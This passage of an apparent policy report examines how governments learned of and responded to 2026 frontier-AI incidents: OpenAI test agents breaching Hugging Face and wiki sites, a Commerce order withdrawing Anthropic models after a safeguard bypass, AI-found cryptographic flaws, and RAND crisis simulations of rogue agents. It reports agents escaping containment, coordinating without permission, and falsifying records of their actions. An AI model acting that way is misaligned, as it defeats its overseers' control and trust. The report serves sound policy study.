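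Seetharaman and Satter's sources said that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki activity for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. It acknowledged the activity on 5 September, the day after the story appeared. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had not disclosed the episode because the episode resembled ones it had already shared.

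This is a weak reason. The agents at Hugging Face were taking a hacking test, but Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, took the wiki edits as a sign that such behaviour was not confined to hacking tests. The wiki's owners also had an interest in knowing who was rewriting their pages, whether or not the behaviour was new to OpenAI.

*Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how Wikimedia, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, found OpenAI's agents on its platforms after its staff read news reports and investigated. The agents had changed a citation tool's settings, apparently to fetch data from other sites through it, and had tried and failed to break into a note-taking service. They had also made millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage of a data service in May. Wikimedia found no evidence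 that the agents had compromised any data.

| Site | First known activity | Public disclosure | Delay | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | 5 days; 10 days | Hugging Face |
| DseWiki | 24 May | 4 September | 103 days | Outside researchers |
| Wikimedia | May, if the agents contributed to the outage | 5 October | At least 127 days | Wikimedia staff |

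The starting date for DseWiki is the date of the first successful edit in the researchers' report, as given by tbreak. The Medicare breach became public after 97 days, and DseWiki took about as long. In September, Fortune (2026) reported data showing that OpenAI's agents had reached 12 more websites.

The Hugging Face breach became public quickly partly because the damage was serious, and partly because the company had a capable security team and chose to publish. Governments cannot count on every victim to have such a team or to publish. Smaller organisations depend more on the developer to tell them about an incident, and in these cases they waited months.

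The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when. The EU's AI Act sets deadlines for such reports, and without the date outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met them.

### The American guidance of October 2026

In October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CISA and the NSA published ten voluntary practices for incidents involving rogue AI agents. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, according to Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*.

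Covering all five makes sense because OpenAI's problems in July involved more than one of them. Its tools detected suspicious activity twice before the breach, but its staff had no clear rule for when agents' behaviour required them to stop a test. Better detection would have achieved little without such a rule.

The main weakness is that the practices are voluntary, so a company that wants to keep an incident quiet can ignore the part about reporting. The practices also give no agency the power to demand logs or order a company to suspend a test.

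As part of a voluntary plan, OpenAI is writing rules for when staff must escalate an incident and clarifying who may pause a test or isolate a system. The triggers for escalation include attempts to get round boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. OpenAI's staff had seen both by the end of June, so effective rules of this kind would have required escalation before the agents reached Hugging Face. The plan's list of decisions to assign includes notifying affected parties "where appropriate", but does not mention notifying a government.

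### Loss of control or a badly contained test?

People disagree about what kind of incident this was. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, calls it a loss of control. The agents got past barriers meant to contain them, coordinated without permission and continued for days. METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising in their reasoning that it was outside their task. At least 7% of the transcripts it studied contained false records of what an agent had done, though these were small, easily spotted experiments in tampering.

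There is also a good case for calling the breach a badly contained test. KQED pointed out that the models had been told to hack, though not to break into another company. OpenAI had removed their safeguards, given them impossible tasks and let them continue after two alerts. Greenblatt wrote that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, and nothing suggests they had any aim beyond passing the test. OpenAI could also end the runs once it decided to.

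These descriptions are compatible. The breach fits RAND's definition of a loss of control, since human oversight failed for a time, largely because of poor containment. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment (getting models to act as their developers intend) as of security.

How officials classify the breach affects who responds. If they treat it as a cyber incident, Presidential Policy Directive 41 assigns the FBI to investigate and CISA to help the victim. The directive names no lead agency for a loss of control. If officials regard the breach as a test that went wrong, they may leave it to the company. California came close to this last position when its emergency services office told a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Mission Local describes the law as covering a limited set of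 incidents that happen outside an evaluation.

Treating the breach purely as a cyberattack would have sent help to the wrong place. Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and was repairing its systems by 16 July, but agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. CISA could have helped Hugging Face without affecting those agents. Someone also had to get OpenAI to stop its tests, and no federal agency was clearly assigned to do that. Governments could settle this in advance by keeping the usual lead cyber agency for the victim and naming a second agency to deal with the developer, however the incident is eventually classified.

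## Washington's 2026 model withdrawal order and cryptography warning

Twice in 2026, the US government learned of a danger from frontier AI before it caused any known public harm, whereas in the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches, governments heard about OpenAI's agents only after the agents had broken in. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to deny foreigners access to its two most advanced models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI privately told the government that they had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet.

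### A restricted model and a voluntary framework

In April 2026 Anthropic chose not to release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was so good at hacking. Instead, Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme to help them secure their own software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was unsure how much better the model was at finding them.

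Anthropic made this decision itself, and another developer with a similar model could have decided differently. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order meant to give the government an earlier look at such models. The White House had postponed a signing ceremony in May while officials disagreed about how far the order should go (Duque, 2026, *What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing*). The final order lets developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. It also set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of essential services can share information about software flaws.

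Both parts are voluntary, and the order disclaims any mandatory licensing. Just Security, a legal website, argued that Trump could not lawfully have imposed licensing without relying on an existing statute or having Congress pass a new one. The Commerce Department relied on an existing statute ten days after he signed the order.

### How an export law reached an American company

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos, for general use. Its safeguards sent some risky requests to a weaker model. Researchers at Amazon got past the safeguards and used Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and write code that exploited them, according to *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), the law firm Spencer Fane's account of the summer's events.

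On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is informed" letter to Anthropic. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, uses such letters to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular item, without writing a general rule. Lutnick invoked the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, according to *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* (Cyber Security News). He said he was concerned that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters report relayed by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*.

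The letter also affected Anthropic's business within the United States, because American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national there as a "deemed export". Anthropic therefore needed a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including its own employees in California. It had about 90 minutes to comply and could not check every user's nationality in that time, so it disabled both models worldwide.

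Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the move unprecedented because it covered access to a model as well as the model itself. A customer who queries Fable 5 gets an answer but never receives the weights, so it is debatable whether anything has been exported. Anthropic complied and then negotiated, so the episode gives little idea of whether a court would accept the government's reading.

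Export controls are also an awkward way to withdraw a model in an emergency. Under the letter, American users lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. A developer that verified its customers' nationality could have kept serving Americans, including criminals. Such a letter also would not reliably have stopped the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach, since OpenAI's American staff could have kept running them.

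### A decision by one department

Lutnick's department acted alone. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but BIS can send an "is informed" letter without their formal approval.

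Kessler would not confirm or deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member of Congress asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assesses models. It is unclear from his answer whether CAISI had tested Amazon's bypass before Lutnick signed.

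Commerce issued a binding order within three days of Fable 5's release by skipping the convening stage. It had a reasonable case for hurrying. If the bypass worked as Amazon's researchers described, each day online gave more people a chance to discover it, and the government could let the model return if the order proved mistaken. Officials also doubted that Anthropic would fix the problem on its own. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said the company had been unwilling to address the government's concerns and had damaged its trust.

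The evidence of danger was weaker than the order implied. Anthropic found in tests that less capable models could reproduce what Amazon's researchers had done, and over 80 cybersecurity executives said in an open letter that the government was exaggerating the threat. If attackers could get the same help elsewhere, withdrawing Fable 5 would not have hindered them much. The government could have argued that the bypass might unlock more dangerous skills than Amazon had demonstrated, but CAISI or outside experts could have made some progress on that technical question in a day or two.

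There was probably time for a brief consultation. Several bodies had to approve the rescue of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, and they did so in a weekend. A rule that a second department must agree within, say, 24 hours would have slowed the June order slightly and given somebody outside Commerce a reason to question the evidence. The potential harm from a mistake justified that delay, because customers around the world lost, without warning, models that their businesses depended on.

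### What Anthropic had to agree to

The controls lasted 18 days. Commerce first authorised access for specific trusted partners, then withdrew the licence requirement entirely in a letter dated 30 June (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). The models returned on 1 July.

Anthropic had to repair the immediate problem and make promises about future models. It added a classifier, a program that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISI called it "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic also agreed to:

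- give the government access to frontier models before release
- share information quickly about new ways round its safeguards
- report malicious activity
- set aside computing power for joint research
- work towards a security standard for the whole industry.

Blocking 99% of attempts still leaves some risk from a persistent attacker. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once ($1 - 0.99^{100}$). In practice, Anthropic could notice and ban a user who kept trying, so its promise to look for malicious activity may matter as much as the classifier.

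Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick gave no criteria for reimposing them and that the commitments don't bind other developers. So if Commerce withdraws another company's model, the two sides may have to negotiate its return from scratch. The June order took effect within hours, so agreed tests for a model's return would probably have saved more time than a faster order.

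### Licensing without a statute

Two weeks after the Anthropic letter, the administration limited another release without a formal order. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says the company did this under pressure from the administration. Kessler later told Congress that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route in the executive order.

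Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and describes the framework as voluntary in name only. A developer may decline to show the government its model, but it knows that Commerce can withdraw the model at 90 minutes' notice.

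The rules of this system are largely secret. Officials had until 1 August to decide how to designate the models the framework covers, but they made no public announcement by then. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In November, according to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico, in remarks quoted by PYMNTS, that the system was "opaque, almost vibes-based" and that officials had not hired the experts they needed.

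Members of Congress raised similar concerns. In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), Rep. Liccardo's office told Lutnick that his order appeared to be a significant new use of export law, with implications for the wider industry. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies. In August five senators asked which agencies were responsible for evaluating models, what standards they used and how a company could appeal.

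Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but argued that this power should come from a statute and that the process should be transparent, fair and based on technical facts. This is the best version of the criticism because it accepts the need for speed. Export law gave Commerce some authority, but Congress wrote that law to control who receives a technology, and it has no test for whether a model is safe enough to release. Without a published test, a developer cannot know in advance which discoveries to report or what would lead to a withdrawal.

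### Who heard about the cryptographic weaknesses, and when

Encryption depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A powerful enough quantum computer could solve some of them, so NIST, the American standards agency, has published "post-quantum" standards that rely on different mathematics. A second reason to switch emerged in late 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use while testing unreleased AI models.

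The two companies "promptly reported" these weaknesses to the US government, according to the joint statement Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders cannot check how prompt the reports were.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| "Recent months" | The companies find the weaknesses and report them to the US government |
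| Weeks before 3 December | The NSA reportedly asks both companies to pause cryptography research |
| Not public | American officials tell Britain's cyber agency, the NCSC, through classified channels |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes separate research on a theoretical attack on post-quantum cryptography |
| 2 December | American agencies tell the public that AI companies have made discoveries; the NCSC issues its own advice |
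| 3 December | The NCSC confirms that the discovery is new and valid |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI say the discoveries are theirs |

The New York Times reported the request to pause, as summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The NSA also reportedly wanted the companies to limit any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with it. Neither the NSA nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied this when the report appeared. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likens the agency's efforts to a secret regulatory regime.

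A pause would reduce the number of people who could leak or misuse a dangerous result. The companies replied in their statement that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two companies found weaknesses independently, which lends some support to this argument, since a third could presumably do the same. However, it is also a reason to keep the methods secret, because a published method would save a hostile government the work of finding one.

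### Two warnings on the same day

The government had weeks to prepare its announcement and still confused people. On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". In a separate notice the same day, the NSA called them "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

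Both statements could be accurate because the NSA addressed its notice to the people who run and supply the government's most sensitive networks. Foreign intelligence agencies already collect encrypted messages, hoping to read them later. A military secret may still be valuable in ten years, but most people's shopping details will not be, so the same weakness can be urgent for the Pentagon and unimportant to most of the public. The agencies could have avoided much of the confusion by explaining this in one document.

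Anthropic's unrelated publication two days earlier made things worse. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds: AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography* that it was unclear whether the agencies were referring to that research. The NSA had also told operators to remove several encryption methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, without saying whether anybody had broken them. Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply. The Financial Times then reported that the discoveries had not broken RSA-2048, an encryption standard used in online finance, according to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026).

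Britain's message was clearer. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery concerned algorithms in current use and was unrelated to Anthropic's paper (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse said there was no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, but he referred journalists to the NSA for questions about who had made it. The prime minister's office also said the danger was not imminent (The News International, 2026, *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat*). British officials could reassure the public because the Americans had shared the substance of the discovery with them, but they needed Washington's permission to say more.

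On 5 December the companies and the administration released coordinated statements to calm the public. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes them as an attempt to avoid repeating the chaotic announcements earlier in the week. The companies' main points were that the weaknesses were theirs and that the post-quantum standards were intact. The first announcement could have included both points at little apparent risk.

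Withholding the names of the algorithms is easier to justify. Hackers can learn where to look from a name alone, as they did from the PHP leak in October. Secrecy normally hurts defenders too, because they cannot tell which systems to repair first. That matters less here, because the advice is to move to post-quantum cryptography whichever algorithm is weak.

That move will take far longer than any of the earlier stages. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their deadline forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. A separate executive order in June gave federal agencies until 2030 or 2031, depending on the type of cryptography, to convert their most important systems, and until 2035 to finish. Britain still aims to convert its highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, four years after the announcement. A few weeks of advance notice is short compared with these timelines, so governments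 gain more from speeding up the replacement than from learning of the discovery slightly sooner.

### The coordination group and the task force

The administration created two bodies between the June order and the December warning. In July it set up the group that Trump's executive order had called for. AI developers and providers of essential services use the group to share the software vulnerabilities they discover and coordinate their responses. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that developers of open-source models are also taking part. Trump had assigned the Treasury, the Defense Department, the NSA and the national cyber director to create the group.

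This group could save time when a model finds a flaw in software that hospitals or banks use, because the participants would already know whom to contact. It is less suited to an incident where an agent escapes its developer's control, because the urgent task then is to stop the agent. The White House announced the group the same week Hugging Face disclosed its breach, and there is no public evidence that the group helped with the response.

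The second body has a wider remit. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", named after the administration's preferred term for AI. It is supposed to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force adopted its charter within two weeks (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

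The task force must also carry out an accord between the White House and six frontier developers. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, says that Clayton may let the industry set up its own organisation to write safety and security standards. Such a body could draw on expertise the government lacks, but it would be a poor choice for deciding when a member company must report its own failure, because the other members might be lenient in the expectation of needing the same treatment later.

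Critics doubt that the task force has the right people, and CISA is not on it. Geller raised the problem the day after the announcement in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026). Experts told Geller in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (2026) that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. CISA leads technical help for victims under Presidential Policy Directive 41, so the task force would have to bring it in from outside during an incident like the Hugging Face breach.

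Despite its absence, CISA has taken part in some AI work, joining October's guidance on rogue agents and the statement of 2 December. But adding an agency after a crisis starts takes time, as when the Pentagon tried to add the FAA to its conference call on 11 September 2001. The simplest remedy would be to give CISA a seat. Clayton also has to settle disputes between what *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) calls "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". These disputes could slow decisions more than a missing agency would.

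The December warning was an early test of the two-month-old task force. The danger was clearly within its remit, but the task force did not prevent the conflicting notices of 2 December. Clayton's public statement came three days later.

### Why the government heard early

| | Withdrawal order | Cryptographic weaknesses | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who found the problem | Amazon's researchers | Anthropic and OpenAI | OpenAI |
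| Time before the affected government heard | Not public, but the order came 3 days after release | Not public; "promptly", according to the companies | 83 days |
| First known government action | Order to Anthropic | Reported request to pause research | Validation and repair of the server |
| Longest known delay after the government heard | 18 days until Commerce lifted the controls | Months to years to replace cryptography | 9 days to reach the prime minister's office |

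In June another company found the problem with the developer's model, so the government did not depend on the developer to report it. Outside testing is a useful safeguard when a developer is slow to report a problem or has not noticed it, but it works only for models that outsiders can use. Nobody outside OpenAI could have tested the unreleased model that broke into the Medicare portal.

The cryptography case is better evidence that developers can report early, but it does not show that they will report their own failures. Anthropic and OpenAI were looking for such weaknesses and understood what they had found. The flaws were in public mathematics that neither company had created, so reporting them brought credit and little legal risk. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had to admit to its own agent's intrusion and waited at least 29 days to do so. Since OpenAI behaved so differently within a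 few months, its incentives probably mattered more than its ability to contact officials.

Anthropic reported the cryptographic weaknesses even though the June order, which showed how abruptly the government could act on bad news, could have made it more secretive. Its June commitments to share security information may have helped, or it may have feared the consequences of staying quiet. Neither explanation helps much in predicting whether a small developer would report a similar problem if it had no working relationship with the government and might lose its only product to a 90-minute order.

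Early notice also makes a response harder to judge afterwards. No serious attack using Fable 5 is publicly known, which could mean the order prevented one or that the danger was small. Officials who act before harm occurs will often face this doubt, so they need to record what they knew and why they acted. The main public explanations of the June order came from anonymous officials, a leaked letter and Kessler's testimony to Congress in July.

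## Simulated National Security Council meetings on AI crises

Little is publicly known about what the NSC did during the incidents of 2026, so simulations are the best available evidence of how an NSC meeting on an AI crisis might go. The research organisation RAND runs two-hour exercises that simulate a meeting of the NSC's cabinet-level Principals Committee. In one scenario, which four groups played in 2025, AI agents spread around the world and start taking over factories. All four groups wanted to shut down the infected systems but questioned whether the US government could.

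### How the exercises work

RAND calls these the "Day After AGI" exercises. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that could do any intellectual task a person can, though experts disagree about the definition. *Strategic Information Warfare*, an earlier RAND report, describes how RAND researchers used "The Day After" exercises first to study nuclear proliferation and then to study attacks on information systems.

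Ten to 16 people take part in each exercise, and they don't need to prepare. A facilitator plays the national security advisor and the others usually play members of the Principals Committee. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They ask questions, discuss options that their fictional staffs have drafted, and recommend a response to the president. The crisis then develops, usually for the worse, and they repeat these steps. They have about an hour for each recommendation, including the briefing.

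RAND had run 52 exercises with nine scenarios by October 2025, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, according to Girven, one of the researchers involved. At two hours per exercise, that is about 700 participants, or fewer if some people played more than once. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations. RAND's European branch has used the same method with officials in three countries.

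| Scenario | Runs | Participants | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | 10–16 per run | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year; an American company then says it has already got there and asks for government support |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 50 in total | An unknown attacker hits vehicles, robots and infrastructure; the culprits turn out to be AI agents that nobody controls |
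| Viral Uplift | 10 | 119 in total | An AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to get similar weapons |
| FlowGPT (Europe) | 3 | 15–20 per run | Criminals use a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks; a competitor then releases an equally capable model with few safeguards |

The Robot Insurgency groups differed a lot in experience. Of the 50 participants, seven were current or former senior officials of the kind who attend such meetings, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The fourth group had only officials, while nine of the 12 people in the third were junior analysts. The officials came from the Defense, State, Treasury and Commerce departments and the intelligence agencies, among others.

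### From an unexplained attack to rogue agents

The Robot Insurgency scenario opens with a cyberattack that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The attackers have struck autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks. Other countries report similar attacks, and American intelligence agencies cannot tell who is responsible.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) found that participants wanted very different responses depending on who they thought was behind the attack. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves, such as one in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was an AI agent acting on its own, they would need China's help quickly to lock down networks. These responses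 conflict, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation in the same week.

The groups found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible. They could strengthen the cyber defences of essential infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Taiwan's checks on passengers from Wuhan, which began on 31 December 2019, were a similar first step, although isolating a data centre would disrupt far more people. Participants also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive measures.

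In the second turn, a week later, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide, and nobody knows their goals or how to communicate with them. All four groups wanted to attack the agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telecommunications that officials would need to coordinate a response. English hospitals had a milder version of this problem when they lost email during WannaCry.

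By the end, the groups broadly advised isolating or shutting down the systems the agents were using, counterattacking if possible, restoring essential services from backups, and working with other countries, including China. Smith and colleagues pool the four discussions, so they do not give each group's final recommendation or how long it took to agree on one. The lack of timings is unfortunate because reaching agreement is one of the few parts of a response that an exercise like this could time.

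### What the participants lacked

Participants wanted to know who the attacker was, which systems were most vulnerable, and which infrastructure to disconnect first. Without a better list, they used the Department of Homeland Security's general categories of critical infrastructure. They also could not estimate how much economic damage their own emergency measures would do.

Participants had more serious doubts about carrying out a shutdown. Officials would have to know where the vulnerable machines were, reach the companies that made or operated them, some of which were abroad, and be able to switch the machines off even after an agent had taken control. Some participants suggested building physical switches into the machines. Two groups discussed how putting such switches in so many products would affect security and civil rights. A hacker who gained control of the switches could trigger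 a shutdown.

Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once rogue agents had spread as far as they had in the second turn. If so, meeting faster in the second week would achieve little, and the outcome would depend on the first week and on preparations made before the attack.

Participants also wanted a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly. They recognised that AI companies employ most of the people who could do this, so the government might need the companies' help. That works well if the company helping didn't build the model, but the company best placed to explain a rogue agent may be the one that built it. In every group, some participants argued that defenders would need AI of their own. Hugging Face's experience in July 2026 supports this argument, since it used an AI model to analyse its attackers' actions in hours. A government that switched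 off data centres indiscriminately could lose that help.

Participants disagreed most clearly over what to ask of the public. Some wanted civilians to help by destroying machines that could become dangerous. Others replied that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery and could make the crisis worse. Two groups discussed this, and neither reached a consensus.

### Disagreements in the other American scenarios

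In the Two Moonshots scenario, participants disagreed about what the government should try to achieve. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* that those most worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or counter China's progress, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. Faster coordination would not resolve a disagreement like this, and a real Principals Committee could easily have to send it to the president.

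Participants who expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal processes. Real officials could plausibly do the same, since the Commerce Department skipped interagency review when it ordered Anthropic to restrict its models in June 2026.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the groups disagreed about whether AI transforms biological threats or only adds to them, and about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them. But they gave the highest priority to better disease surveillance and early warning, even though someone else had already detected the crisis they were asked to manage.

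### European officials and the threshold for a crisis

The European exercises come closest to testing recognition. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in which senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer the government had funded, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks.

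The officials had no agreed threshold for when an AI incident becomes a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. The 26 deaths in Los Angeles had settled that question for the American groups before they met. A steady increase in cybercrime has no such obvious turning point, and the real incidents of 2026 were more like that increase than like the Los Angeles attack.

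The officials also had no independent way to assess the model, so they relied on what its developer chose to tell them. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company or supervised it badly. Australia also relied on a developer for information a few months later, when most of what it knew about the Medicare breach came from OpenAI.

In the second turn, a competitor released an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, so the government could no longer limit the harm by pressuring one developer. Officials then needed to protect the likely victims, but national agencies had no baseline assessment of which systems were most exposed. Officials also found international negotiations too slow to help during the crisis.

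### Exercises with companies and Congress

RAND's exercises mostly leave out the exchange of information between a company and the government, which caused long delays in 2026. CISA rehearsed this exchange in June 2024, in the first federal exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 experts, including participants from the FBI, the NSA and OpenAI, spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia practising how their organisations would share information and work together. In its announcement, CISA gave no findings about how well they did, but said the exercise would inform a playbook for handling AI incidents.

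OpenAI's participation did not prevent its slow disclosures two years later. The 2024 scenario may have prepared it poorly, because one participating company described the scenario as the compromise of an AI system, whereas in July 2026 OpenAI's own agents were the attackers and OpenAI had to recognise and report what they had done.

In July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, tried a different way of setting the pace in an exercise with members of two House committees. An AI agent played the Chinese government during a crisis over Taiwan. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. The Americans spread their defences widely, so the agent concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. It later attacked logistics software that the Americans had left undefended.

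The AI agent adapted to its opponents' choices, which a prewritten script cannot do. However, the exercise tested how the Americans distributed their defences more than how fast they decided. CSIS recommended that future games vary the amount of warning, which would make them more useful for studying response times.

Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, also ran a full-day exercise with the think tank CIGI in spring 2025. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, which draws on that exercise, urged governments in its preliminary findings to start preparing immediately for the most difficult scenarios, because they were becoming more plausible and might arrive soon.

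G7 finance ministers and central bankers plan joint exercises on AI-driven cyberattacks, according to Colliander's *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (2026). They had not set a date by mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026) describes executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies rehearsing for the public and political backlash after a disaster. Joint exercises with the government would give these companies more practice at warning officials before a disaster happens.

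### How much the exercises can show

A simulated Principals Committee meeting starts after somebody has detected the incident, told the government and persuaded senior officials that it matters. In the Medicare case those steps took 92 days, all of which a comparable exercise for Australian ministers would have skipped. The participants also receive options that real staff would need time to draft. These exercises therefore cannot show that a government would respond quickly, even if every group reached a sensible decision within an hour.

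The scenario's author also decides how fast events move. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, participants learn who attacked them after a week, whether or not they chose to investigate. A week is plausible, since OpenAI and Hugging Face needed nine days to work out whose agents had broken into Hugging Face. But a hesitant group faces the same second turn as a decisive one, so the exercise cannot measure how much harm delay causes. In a week, the number of compromised systems would grow 128-fold if it doubled every day, but only twofold if it doubled every week.

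Most of the participants were not people who would attend the real meeting, and RAND chose them partly for their knowledge of AI or interest in it. They had no other crises to deal with and would not have to answer for a mistake. This could have made them bolder or better informed than real officials. The bank rehearsal of October 2014 was more realistic in this respect, because several of the officials who took part were still in senior positions when Silicon Valley Bank failed.

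RAND's list of missing capabilities also warrants some caution. Its researchers designed the exercises to find out what participants wished they had, so they were bound to get a list. Participants may also overlook powers that already exist. In 2025, few of them would have thought of using an export-control letter to withdraw an AI model in 90 minutes.

The best defense of RAND's exercises is that they are meant to improve preparedness, as Girven describes the goal, rather than to predict how a crisis would go. The four Robot Insurgency runs took only about 100 hours of participants' time in total. If nobody in a room of experienced officials knows how to order a shutdown, that is worth discovering before an attack, regardless of who wrote the script or how fast the fictional agents spread. Some of the gaps have also turned out to be real. Participants in 2025 asked for a quick way to trace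 an agent to its owner, and a year later neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI had one.
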